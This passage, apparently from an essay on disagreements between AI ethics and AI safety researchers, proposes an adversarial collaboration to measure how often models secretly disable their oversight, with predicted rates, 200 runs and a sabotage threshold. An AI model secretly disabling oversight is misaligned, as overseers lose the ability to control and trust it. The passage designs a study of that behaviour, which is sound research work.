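| Values | Agreement on measures, with separate reasons | Which harm matters more |
| Diagnosis: bad engineering or bad companies | Joint work on one problem | Who should get the money and authority |
| Trust | Neutral arbiters, and checks on past claims | Dislike |

Research on scheming would suit an adversarial collaboration, because the disagreement is about what present models do, and those models can be tested repeatedly. Researchers who worry about scheming could predict that a model will secretly disable its oversight in at least 5% of realistic runs, and those who doubt it could predict 1% or less. Both sides could then approve the wording of the model's instructions, including a version without the phrase "at all costs", and a comparison condition in which the model has nothing to gain by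 misbehaving.

Suppose they agree on 200 independent runs, with six or more cases of sabotage counting for the worried side. If the true rate were 1%, the worried side would win by luck about 1.6% of the time. If it were 5%, the doubters would win by luck about 6% of the time. If it were between 1% and 5%, both predictions would be wrong, and the six-case threshold would be a poor guide to which was closer. The runs would also have to be independent, unlike those in the AI Security Institute's July test.

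An ethics researcher should help design an experiment like this, even if doing so doesn't improve relations between the two fields. She is likely to ask who would be harmed if the test leaked onto the internet, and whether the invented office in the scenario resembles a real one. She might also want to count ordinary failures, such as the model giving a customer wrong information, which could be far more common than sabotage.

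Distrust is the hardest problem, because every method here needs some trust to start. Participants in Isch and colleagues' survey advised choosing an opponent who is open and respectful, which rules out many of the people whose quarrels made the AI dispute famous. Their junior colleagues are better candidates. A doctoral student who publishes at FAccT and another who works on alignment have less reputation to defend, and could run the scheming experiment with an arbiter whom both supervisors accept. The supervisors would need to sign the predictions before the first run.
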